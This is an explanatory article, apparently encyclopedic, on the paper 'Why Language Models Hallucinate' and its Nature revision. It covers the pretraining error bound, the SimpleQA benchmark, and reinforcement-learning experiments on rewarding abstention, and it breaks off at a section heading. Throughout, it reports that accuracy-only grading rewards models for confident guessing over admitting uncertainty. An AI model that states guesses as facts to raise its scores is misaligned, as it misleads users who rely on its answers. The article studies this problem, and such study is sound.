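# "Why Language Models Hallucinate": OpenAI's 2025 paper on grading, guessing and abstention

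## The paper and the terms it uses

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. In September 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of the Georgia Institute of Technology posted a paper on why models hallucinate and why years of work have not stopped it. They argue that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, makes some false statements likely even if every sentence in the text is true. Later training should remove these errors, and does remove many, but developers judge models largely by test scores, and most tests give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A model that guesses when it doesn't know will therefore tend to outscore an equally knowledgeable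 one that says "I don't know".

The preprint opens with a small trial. The authors asked DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a wrong date in each of three attempts. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, reports that a widely used chatbot similarly gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all wrong. Nobody can work out a birthday from other facts about a person, so a model that has not learned the date from its training text can only guess, even though the prompt here allowed it not to answer. The dates also differed between attempts, which suggests guessing, since a model that had learned the date would presumably have repeated it. The trial covers one question about one man, so it illustrates the kind of error the authors mean but does not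 measure how common it is.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" supports its claims about pretraining and tests in different ways. The claim about pretraining rests on a theorem that gives a lower bound on the errors of a model trained only to predict text. The claim about tests combines simple arithmetic (if abstaining earns nothing, an answer can only help) with the claim that companies tune and select models to score well under such rules. OpenAI states this part of the argument fairly carefully, acknowledging in its post that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations and claiming only that most of them encourage guessing. As an example, it compares two of its own models and shows that the one with slightly higher accuracy made nearly three times as many errors.

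### From preprint to *Nature*

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* appeared as a preprint on 4 September 2025, and OpenAI published a summary under the same title the next day. *Nature* had received a manuscript on 1 July. The journal accepted the paper on 15 April 2026, put it online on 22 April and included it in the 28 May issue. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave the journal version a new title, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and put the half of the argument about tests first.

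They also replaced the birthday with a new opening question, which is what "PGGB" stands for. On 11 November 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer (DeepSeek's was "Perfect Guard Group Buy"). A diagram in the article expands it as Production Guild of Great Britain. The acronym is perhaps the better example, because an assistant can honestly reply either by saying that it doesn't know or by asking where the user came across the letters.

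The more substantial additions concern the remedy. The preprint had already proposed that test questions should state how confident the model needs to be before answering. The revision calls any question that makes its scoring clear to the test-taker "open rubric", and adds experiments with such questions on four models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

Three of the paper's four authors, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, declare that they are or were OpenAI employees. Zhang has since moved to Isara Laboratories, and Vempala declares no competing interests. Kalai and Vempala conceived the project and developed the theory, Kalai and Nachum designed the experiments, and Kalai and Zhang chose the benchmarks for a survey of how existing tests treat abstention. The affiliation matters little for the theorems, which anyone can check, but it matters more for the diagnosis, because OpenAI sells language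 models and has an obvious interest in blaming hallucination partly on tests the whole field uses. However, the paper's cautionary example is one of OpenAI's own products, and the code for the experiments is public.

### Pretraining, post-training and hallucination

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities together gives a probability for the whole text, so the model defines a probability distribution over texts. Training adjusts this distribution to make the real text as probable as possible, without labeling any sentence true or false. Researchers call the result a base model. If a user types "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model is likely to continue with a date, because dates usually follow such words.

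Post-training covers everything developers do afterwards to turn this autocomplete system into an assistant. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. All the chatbots the public uses have gone through post-training, and Kalai and colleagues accept that it has cut hallucinations substantially. Their theorem is about base models, so it does not by itself explain any error a finished chatbot makes. To explain those errors, the paper also needs its claim about tests.

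Here, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. Gibberish and fiction requested by a user do not count. The source of the falsehood does not matter, so a wrong date counts whether the model picked it up from a faulty web page or made it up. Other researchers define the term differently. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, include answers "not substantiated by evidence", which could cover a correct guess.

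Kalai and his co-authors mostly avoid defining hallucination. Their mathematics requires only a set of responses that count as errors, however the borderline cases are settled. They count a long response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. This simplifies the proofs, but it treats a biography with one wrong date the same as one that is wrong throughout.

### Abstention and calibration

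An abstention is a response that gives no specific answer, such as "I don't know" or a request for more context. A model's results on a test of factual questions can be given as three percentages that add up to 100%: its accuracy (the share of questions it answered correctly), its error rate (the share it answered wrongly) and its abstention rate. The error rate is a share of all the questions, not just the ones the model attempted. When Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, it had an accuracy of 28.9%, an error rate of 36.1% and an abstention rate of 35.0%, which means it got more than half of the questions it attempted wrong.

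A model is calibrated when the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often those statements are true. Kalai and colleagues explain this with the example of a weather forecaster, borrowed from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid. The weakest requirement is that the forecaster's average prediction match the share of days on which it rains. A stricter one is that the two also match on just the days when the forecast was above some figure, say 60%. Dawid's standard is stricter still, requiring rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

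A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Similarly, a language model asked for a birthday that its training text never mentioned is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, but any date it produces will almost certainly be wrong. Low confidence prevents a hallucination only if it leads the model to abstain.

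This also explains the remark in the *Nature* article that a model *should* be poorly calibrated after post-training. The article compares the probabilities of a model's outputs with the distribution of its training text. A model that says "I don't know" where the text would have had a date rightly departs from that distribution. The article does not recommend that a model misreport how sure it is.

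Wei and colleagues used two methods to measure a model's confidence from its outputs. They asked models to give a percentage confidence with each answer, and found that higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy but was consistently overstated. They also asked a model each question 100 times and compared how often its most frequent answer came up with how often such answers were right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the two figures roughly matched. So the variation in a model's answers does help show whether to trust them, as Kalai's three birthdays would suggest.

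### SimpleQA

Those measurements come from the paper that introduced SimpleQA, a test OpenAI released in October 2024. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from that test. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno), and models usually answer them without web search.

People hired by OpenAI wrote the questions and supplied a web page supporting each answer. Every question had to have a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. The writers could keep a question only if at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, got it wrong. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two answers disagreed. As a last check, a third person answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The automatic grader marked 56 of these answers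 wrong, and 28 of those were due to a fault in the question or its reference answer, so Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the dataset is faulty.

SimpleQA's writers selected for questions that models tend to get wrong, so a model's error rate on the benchmark is a poor guide to how often it is wrong in ordinary use. SimpleQA is better suited to comparing models and observing what they do when they lack an answer.

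A ChatGPT model compares each SimpleQA response with the reference answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response is correct if it contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it, incorrect if anything in it contradicts the reference answer, and not attempted if it neither contains nor contradicts the reference answer. Hedging doesn't affect the grade. A model that names the wrong footballer is marked incorrect even if it adds that it isn't sure, and one that names the right footballer with the same caveat is marked correct. The SimpleQA error rate therefore includes wrong answers that the model presented as guesses, so it is not quite a hallucination rate, though OpenAI treats the two as the same in its 2025 post.

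Wei and colleagues describe SimpleQA as an evaluation of whether models "know what they know". Their ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and doesn't attempt those it is not confident about. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) similarly describes the aim as many correct answers and few incorrect ones. Accuracy measures only the correct answers, and Wei and colleagues proposed two other ways to summarize the results in a single number.

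One is the F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and the share of attempted questions that the model got right. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* abstentions, it works out as

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

An abstention adds 1 to the denominator and a wrong answer adds 2, so errors do cost more. They do not cost much more, as some of the 2024 results show (all figures are percentages):

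| Model | Accuracy | Abstention rate | Error rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 75.3 | 19.6 | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 35.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.4 |

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini have almost the same F-score, although GPT-4o mini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Kalai pointed out this weakness to the SimpleQA team in July 2024, more than a year before his own paper. He noted that any guess with a more than 50% chance of being right raises the expected F-score. Even less likely guesses can raise it, because the threshold is roughly half the model's current F-score. A model at GPT-4o's level therefore gains from guesses with only a one in five chance of being right.

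The other proposal closes this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If the loss is 9, a model scores above zero only if it gets more than 90% of its attempted questions right, which none of the models in the 2024 tests did. Somebody has to choose the penalty, however, and Wei and colleagues admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

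In practice many people report accuracy alone. Kalai and colleagues remark that this goes against what SimpleQA's creators intended, and cite as an example Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, which gives Gemini 3 a score of 72.1%. That score is from *SimpleQA Verified*, a 1,000-question version of the test. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made it after finding wrong reference answers and much repetition in the original, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept the three grades and the F-score, but Google DeepMind (2025), which employed most of them, then presented the 72.1% as accuracy.

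The research organisation Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions on many models. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page reports the plain share of correct answers, which Epoch considers easier to interpret. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch has added an instruction to every question telling the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and that it should give its single best guess. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so their accuracies reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge. Among the models Epoch retested with the instruction, the average abstention rate fell from 15% to under 1%. This is a reasonable way to measure how many facts a model has stored, but it no longer tests whether a model can tell when it lacks one, which was SimpleQA's original purpose.

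## Why training on error-free text still produces falsehoods

A base model can pick up falsehoods by copying mistakes in its training text. Kalai and colleagues assume the text contains no errors and ask whether a model trained on it would still produce some. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know" or by only reciting passages from its training text. But it would then be bad at predicting new text, which is what pretraining trains models to do. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate of models that predict new text reasonably well.

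### From generating text to classifying it

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" turns a question about generating text into an older and better understood question about classifying it. The plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, are divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors. Half the items in a quiz are then drawn from the training distribution, which contains only valid texts, and the other half are drawn uniformly at random from E. The task is to decide whether each item is valid.

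Any language model can take this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. If the probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, the text counts as "valid", and otherwise as "error". The theorem then reads

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- err_iiv is the share of quiz items the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
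- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts above the threshold, p̂(A) is the share of the model's own output that falls in A, and p(A) is the share of the training distribution that does. It measures one kind of miscalibration.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the wrong quiz answers are errors to which the model assigns too much probability. Each such error appears in the quiz with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, more than twice as often. Below the threshold, the wrong quiz answers are valid texts to which the model assigns too little probability. If a share b of the training distribution lies there, these texts make up b/2 of the quiz. By the definition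 of δ, the model must also put at least b − δ of its probability below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of that, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them with probability at most 1/|E| each. The rest must fall on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as in the case of a single birthday. Suppose the training text never mentioned the date and the model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the quiz wrong. There are two valid responses (the true date and "I don't know") and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 2/364, or about 0.995. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997.

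A model that always says "I don't know" also gets half the quiz wrong if the training distribution always supplies a date. All of the model's output is above the threshold and none of the training distribution is, so δ is 1. The bound is then below zero, so any error rate satisfies it.

### Why δ should be small after pretraining

The argument therefore depends on δ. Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over training texts x. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every text in A, the set of texts above the threshold, by a factor s, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the cross-entropy is p̂(A) − p(A), the model's probability of A minus its probability in the training distribution. The size of this slope is δ. So if δ is not zero, a small change in s in one direction would lower the cross-entropy, and training has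 not reached a local minimum.

This argument depends on the model being flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which seems plausible for a large network. A small δ is also a weak requirement, since δ concerns a single threshold and even a model that spreads its probability evenly over all texts has δ = 0.

The direct evidence is weaker. The OpenAI preprint reproduces a chart from the GPT-4 technical report in which the pretrained model's probabilities closely match its success rate, and the match gets worse after reinforcement learning. But the chart covers four-option multiple-choice questions, not freely generated text. The preprint also suggests that an auditor could estimate δ by comparing training samples with the model's output, but doesn't do this for any model. The auditor would have to know |E|, which is easy to determine for birthdays and nearly impossible for biographies.

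### Facts with no pattern

The quiz is hardest when nothing in a statement indicates whether it is true. Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training data, and the model accepts some share q of the 365 dates as valid. Since any date could be the true one, the model wrongly rejects the true date with probability 1 − q and wrongly accepts a random false date with probability q. True and false dates each make up half the quiz, so on average the model gets half of it wrong, whatever q is. The model's overall error rate on the quiz, err_iiv, is therefore at least roughly half the share of questions whose answers never appeared in training.

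A method that Alan Turing devised, and I. J. Good published in 1953, can estimate that share. The "missing mass" is the probability that the next example drawn from a distribution will be one that has not come up before. Turing's method estimates it as the share of examples so far that have come up exactly once, called singletons. This makes sense because if you remove one example at random from the collection, the chance that the remaining examples contain no copy of it is exactly the share of singletons.

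Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, were the first to connect this estimate to hallucination. Their example is posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of these posts describe a meal that nobody mentions again, then about half of the meals a calibrated model describes should be made up. They assumed that, given the training data, every unseen claim is equally likely to be true, and then relaxed this somewhat. The assumption matters because a model could hallucinate less by learning the habits of people who eat the same lunch every day. *Innovation* (2026) separates their result into two claims. The first is that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least sometimes once the missing mass exceeds a small error term, and the second is that its hallucination rate is then close to the missing mass.

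The 2025 paper adds prompts and abstentions. In its model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others, and the training data consists of N examples that either give the answer or abstain. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. With probability at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

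where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The third term allows for bad luck in sampling. The proof relies on a neat trick: since training cannot depend on answers that are missing from the data, one can pretend that chance picks those answers only after training is over.

Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so the second term is about 0.0055. If the singleton rate is 20% and there are a billion training examples, the sampling term is about 0.005 and the error rate must be at least about 0.19 − δ. With a million examples, the sampling term rises to about 0.118 and the bound falls to about 0.08 − δ. With 100,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it doesn't rule out any error rate.

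Kalai and colleagues also give a matching upper bound, using a calibrated model that memorizes every answer in the data. On other questions, the model abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a billion examples, its error rate is at most about 0.20, so in this setting the singleton rate is very nearly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

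This model gets every singleton right. Its errors are all about people whose birthdays it never saw, and the singletons matter only because they indicate how many such people there are. Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not fix these errors. A calibrated model reproduces those words about as often as people wrote them, but those people were reporting gaps in their own knowledge, not the model's.

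### Patterns the model cannot capture

A model can also fail the quiz when there is a rule to learn. The authors asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 7. This is probably partly because language models process text as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so their input does not spell out the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, went through the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

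The theorem covers such cases too. Let opt(G) be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type could achieve on the quiz. Since err_iiv is at least opt(G) for every model of that type, opt(G) can replace it in the bound. A trigram model, for instance, predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it makes the same prediction, because both end in "out of", even though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind". If the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

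The paper gives no value of opt(G) for modern models, so "poor model" is a much looser explanation than the singleton rate. It can account for almost any error after the fact, but it doesn't predict how many errors a model will make.

The singleton theorem explains little about invented references, which is a real weakness because they are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Authors and publishers want people to notice their work, so a typical book or article is listed in many places, such as the author's web page, a CV and other people's bibliographies. The singleton rate should therefore be low and the bound close to zero. Yet Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that such references "have been a prominent source of hallucinations". They correctly point out that a lower bound doesn't rule out additional errors, and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.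 Kalai and Vempala made much the same point in an earlier paper, and sensibly noted that it is a reason to look references up in a database, even one built entirely from the training data.

### Miao and Kearns's experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models small enough to control. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in February 2026. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They varied the singleton rate (which they call the monofact rate) from 0% to 100% by changing how often records repeated. The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly with the singleton rate, from about 0% to about 50%.

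Hallucination rose with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but at the highest singleton rates the models hallucinated only half as often as those rates alone would suggest. The bound allows for this because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns used the formula as a guide to what should rise or fall, without strictly checking the inequality, and found that the strength of the relationship varied a lot between models and datasets.

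They then fine-tuned four older language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on invented biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again went with fewer hallucinations. They also made models miscalibrated on purpose. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in the training of the smallest model, T5-Small, its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. Its accuracy at completing facts stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving with ordinary training. This broadly matches the trade-off the theorem predicts, in which a model can hallucinate less if it stops matching the distribution of its training data.

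The remedy looks fragile. In the GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition cut it by only 8–10%. Kalai and colleagues write that the study "largely corroborates" their account. That seems fair for the direction of the effect, but the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as the study's reviewers, so the test was not independent.

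### Is hallucination inevitable?

Some readers took the theorem to mean that language models will always hallucinate. Mind Matters' *AI Will Keep Hallucinating, says OpenAI* (2025) quotes a Computerworld report that models "will always produce hallucinations due to fundamental mathematical constraints". In its guide *hallucinations are inherent to ai*, the Illinois Institute of Technology library cites both the paper and Computerworld and tells students that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable".

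The preprint contradicts press reports that hallucinations are inevitable, in a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models". It describes a system that never hallucinates because it answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The bound doesn't rule this out because the system's output looks nothing like the training text, so δ is large. In a talk on the OpenAI paper, Vempala said there was no reason in principle why post-training couldn't reduce hallucination to zero. The press reports' mistake is understandable, since the preprint's abstract says that hallucinations "will arise through natural statistical pressures", but that sentence is about pretrained models.

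Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) defend the stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They treat the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every input, and count any departure from it as a hallucination. Their proof uses diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. They list all possible inputs and all the language models in some broad class, such as those that run in polynomial time (which includes every existing model), at every stage of training. They then define a truth function that differs from the first model's output on the first input, from the second model's on the second input, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about at least one input. A variant of the proof makes each model wrong about infinitely many inputs.

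This result doesn't assume calibration, and in that sense it is more general than Kalai and Vempala's, but I think it tells us much less about chatbots. The proof constructs a truth function specifically to defeat the models on the list, and gives no reason to think that the facts people ask about resemble it. It also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong, since a model can err on infinitely many inputs that are still a negligible share of those it receives. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) makes this second objection.

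Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. Xu and colleagues define hallucination so that "I don't know" counts as one whenever the truth function supplies an answer, although they concede elsewhere that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside sources such as a search engine. If only falsehoods count as hallucinations, as they do for Kalai and colleagues, then hallucination is avoidable in principle. The database-and-calculator system proves this, but it can only answer a fixed set of questions and do arithmetic. Neither theorem shows how much usefulness a general-purpose chatbot would have to give up to be equally safe.

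## Why grading on accuracy alone rewards guessing

Even if hallucination is avoidable in principle, it persists after years of post-training. Kalai and colleagues blame binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including abstentions.

### Observation 1

Suppose a model knows that the grading is binary but not which answers are right. Its beliefs give each possible answer r some probability P(r) of earning the point. Because the score can only be 1 or 0, P(r) is also the expected score of r. Kalai and colleagues assume that the number of plausible responses is finite and that at least one of them earns the point. The probability that some answer is right is therefore 1, and this can't be larger than the sum of the separate probabilities:

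P(r₁) + P(r₂) + … ≥ 1.

The expected scores of the possible answers add up to more than zero, so at least one answer has a positive expected score. Abstaining always scores 0, so it is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the correct answer. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" presents this as Observation 1 and rightly calls the proof trivial. The result also applies to a model with a search engine, which still scores higher on average by guessing when its search finds nothing useful.

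The proof shows that guessing raises the expected score, but not by how much. With n possible answers, the best guess has at least a 1/n chance of being right, so it adds at least a quarter of a point on average on a four-option multiple-choice question, but very little on a question about a birthday. Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 1,000 people a model knows nothing about. A model that always guesses can expect about 3 points (1,000/365 is 2.7) and about 997 false statements, while one that always abstains scores zero and makes no false statements. A ranking by accuracy would put the guesser first, with roughly 0.3% to 0%.

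Few developers would care about a lead that small. The incentive to guess is much stronger when a model can narrow down the possible answers. With two equally likely candidates, a guess earns half a point on average, and half of such guesses will be false.

### Ten benchmarks

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and Zhang examined ten well-known benchmarks. Eight came from two leaderboards that combine several tests, Stanford's HELM Capabilities and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, in which models fix problems in real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields.

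Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for abstaining. GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams without an "I don't know" option. SWE-bench gives the same score for reporting that no fix was found as for submitting a broken one. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly made-up answer.

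The sample is small and the authors chose it, but the tests are influential, and Google and OpenAI have published their models' results on many of them. A more serious weakness is that several of the ten hardly test factual knowledge. IFEval, for example, checks whether a model can follow instructions such as writing a summary without commas, and it is hard to see what abstaining would add. The survey is therefore good evidence that tests rarely give credit for abstaining, but weaker evidence that nine in ten of them reward invented facts.

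Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error as well as accuracy, based on the confidence that models state. Kalai and colleagues point out that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a perfect calibration score.

Adding a hallucination test without changing the existing tests would give developers conflicting incentives, because a model that abstains more often scores lower on all the tests that reward guessing. The preprint gives the contrasting example of a chatbot that starts too many responses with "Certainly". One new test can fix that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

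### o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini

OpenAI's post illustrates the problem by comparing SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The preprint does not include this comparison, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the same accuracies and error rates for a version of the test without web search. All figures below are percentages, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

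| Model | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 46 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 |

The o4-mini model scored two points higher on accuracy by attempting about twice as many questions, but it answered three-quarters of the test incorrectly.

Deducting more than about 0.04 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. If graders deduct L points per error, then over 100 questions gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L, which are equal when L is 2/49. At a penalty of 1, however, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 and o4-mini scores −51. A model that always says "I don't know" would score 0, so by this standard even gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, guesses too much.

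The larger models in the system card differed less than the pair OpenAI picked. Gpt-5-thinking had an accuracy of 55% and an error rate of 40%, against 54% and 46% for its predecessor o3. It abstained on only about 5% of questions, so most of the drop in hallucination on this test was in the smaller model. OpenAI also released two models with downloadable weights in August 2025, the same month as GPT-5, and these rarely abstained. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger one answered 78.2% of SimpleQA questions wrongly and the smaller one 91.4%. The card's figures imply abstention rates of about 5% and 2%.

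The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guessing, since gpt-5-thinking-mini might have the lower accuracy simply because it knows fewer facts. For the *Nature* version, which calls the newer model GPT-5-mini, Kalai and colleagues ran both models again, first with the plain questions and then with an added instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

| Model | Instruction | Accuracy | Error rate | Abstention rate |
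|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | none | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | none | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | best guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | best guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the plain questions, o4-mini was ahead by 4.6 points. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was ahead by 1.6. Both differences are statistically significant. The instruction changed only the prompt, not the models, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy on the plain questions came from abstaining and not from knowing less. This is much better evidence than the comparison in the blog post. (GPT-5-mini abstained more here than in the system card, perhaps because the researchers used a different setup.)

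The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. Without the instruction, it was right on 43% of the questions it attempted. The instruction made it attempt a further 61.7% of the test, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right, assuming it did about as well as before on the rest.

The gap between 43% and 9% shows that a finished model can separate answers that are likely to be true from the rest, imperfectly but well enough to be useful. This bears on a more basic objection to the paper, which russabbott makes in the blog post *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*: language models learn to produce fluent text, and nobody should expect them to tell true statements from false ones as well. That is a fair description of pretraining, and close to what Kalai and colleagues say about it,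 but it does not fully describe finished models.

### Does the grading cause the hallucinations?

The evidence so far shows that grading on accuracy rewards guessing. For this to sustain hallucination, developers must also train or select models for accuracy, and models that learn to guess on tests must also guess in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues assert that developers optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. This is plausible, but the researchers don't measure it, and they never train a model under one grading rule and then under another. OpenAI is therefore right to concede that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

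OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and the system card lists reducing hallucinations as one of the aims of GPT-5's training. This doesn't fit a strong version of the claim, since a developer that cares about errors can evidently accept a lower score. But the difference was only two points on one test, and OpenAI could advertise the lower error rate in return.

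Other researchers have tested part of the causal chain directly by changing the reward a model receives in training. In *TruthRL*, a study from Meta and two American universities, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. One version of the reward was binary, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

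The binary reward should eliminate abstention because it can discourage abstaining but never encourage it. If a group of sampled responses contains only wrong answers and abstentions, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from them. If the group also contains a correct answer, the abstentions score below the average and become less likely.

Before this training, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, averaged 32.1% accuracy and a 53.1% error rate on four sets of questions, without access to documents. With the binary reward, it stopped abstaining altogether, and its accuracy rose to 36.7% and its error rate to 63.3%. The three-way reward lowered accuracy slightly, to 31.0%, but cut the error rate to 20.5%. Qwen2.5 7B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, showed the same pattern. Its error rate was 61.4% before training, 70.6% with the binary reward and 12.9%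 with the three-way reward.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the binary reward doesn't always increase hallucination. They trained the same two models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and again the binary reward ended abstention in both. Qwen's error rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, but Llama's fell from 55.3% to 43.7%. Llama had abstained on only 6% of questions, so it had few abstentions to turn into errors, and its accuracy rose by more than 17 points. Accuracy-based training can therefore reduce hallucination, at least for a while, by teaching a model more answers, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain when it still lacks one.

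Crediting abstention can lead a model to abstain too often. Under the three-way reward, Qwen abstained on 83.0% of the questions in Gao and colleagues' experiment, and its accuracy fell from 23.0% to 11.9%. Its score rose from about −21 to about +7 points per 100 questions, but a user would get only about half as many correct answers. The researchers attribute this to an "abstention trap": early in training, many groups of responses contain only errors and abstentions, which push the model towards abstaining before it has learned to answer correctly. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and calls its results a "dynamical caveat" to the program of Kalai and colleagues.

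A model can be rewarded for abstaining without learning to abstain from everything. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward that gives an abstention as much credit as a correct answer. Qwen3-8B rarely abstained before it was trained with this reward. Afterwards it abstained on 55.2% of questions in one test of factual knowledge and 27.5% in another, but its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. According to the paper, the model kept the answers it was confident of because that let it earn the reward with the least change to its behavior.

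These experiments are good evidence that a binary reward in training suppresses abstention, but they used small models and don't show that public benchmarks lead companies to choose such a reward. A company might reward only correct answers because correctness is easy to check automatically, and it could keep doing so even if every leaderboard changed its scoring. The case for reforming benchmarks depends on leaderboards influencing training, which is the least tested part of the argument.

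### Do people prefer confident answers?

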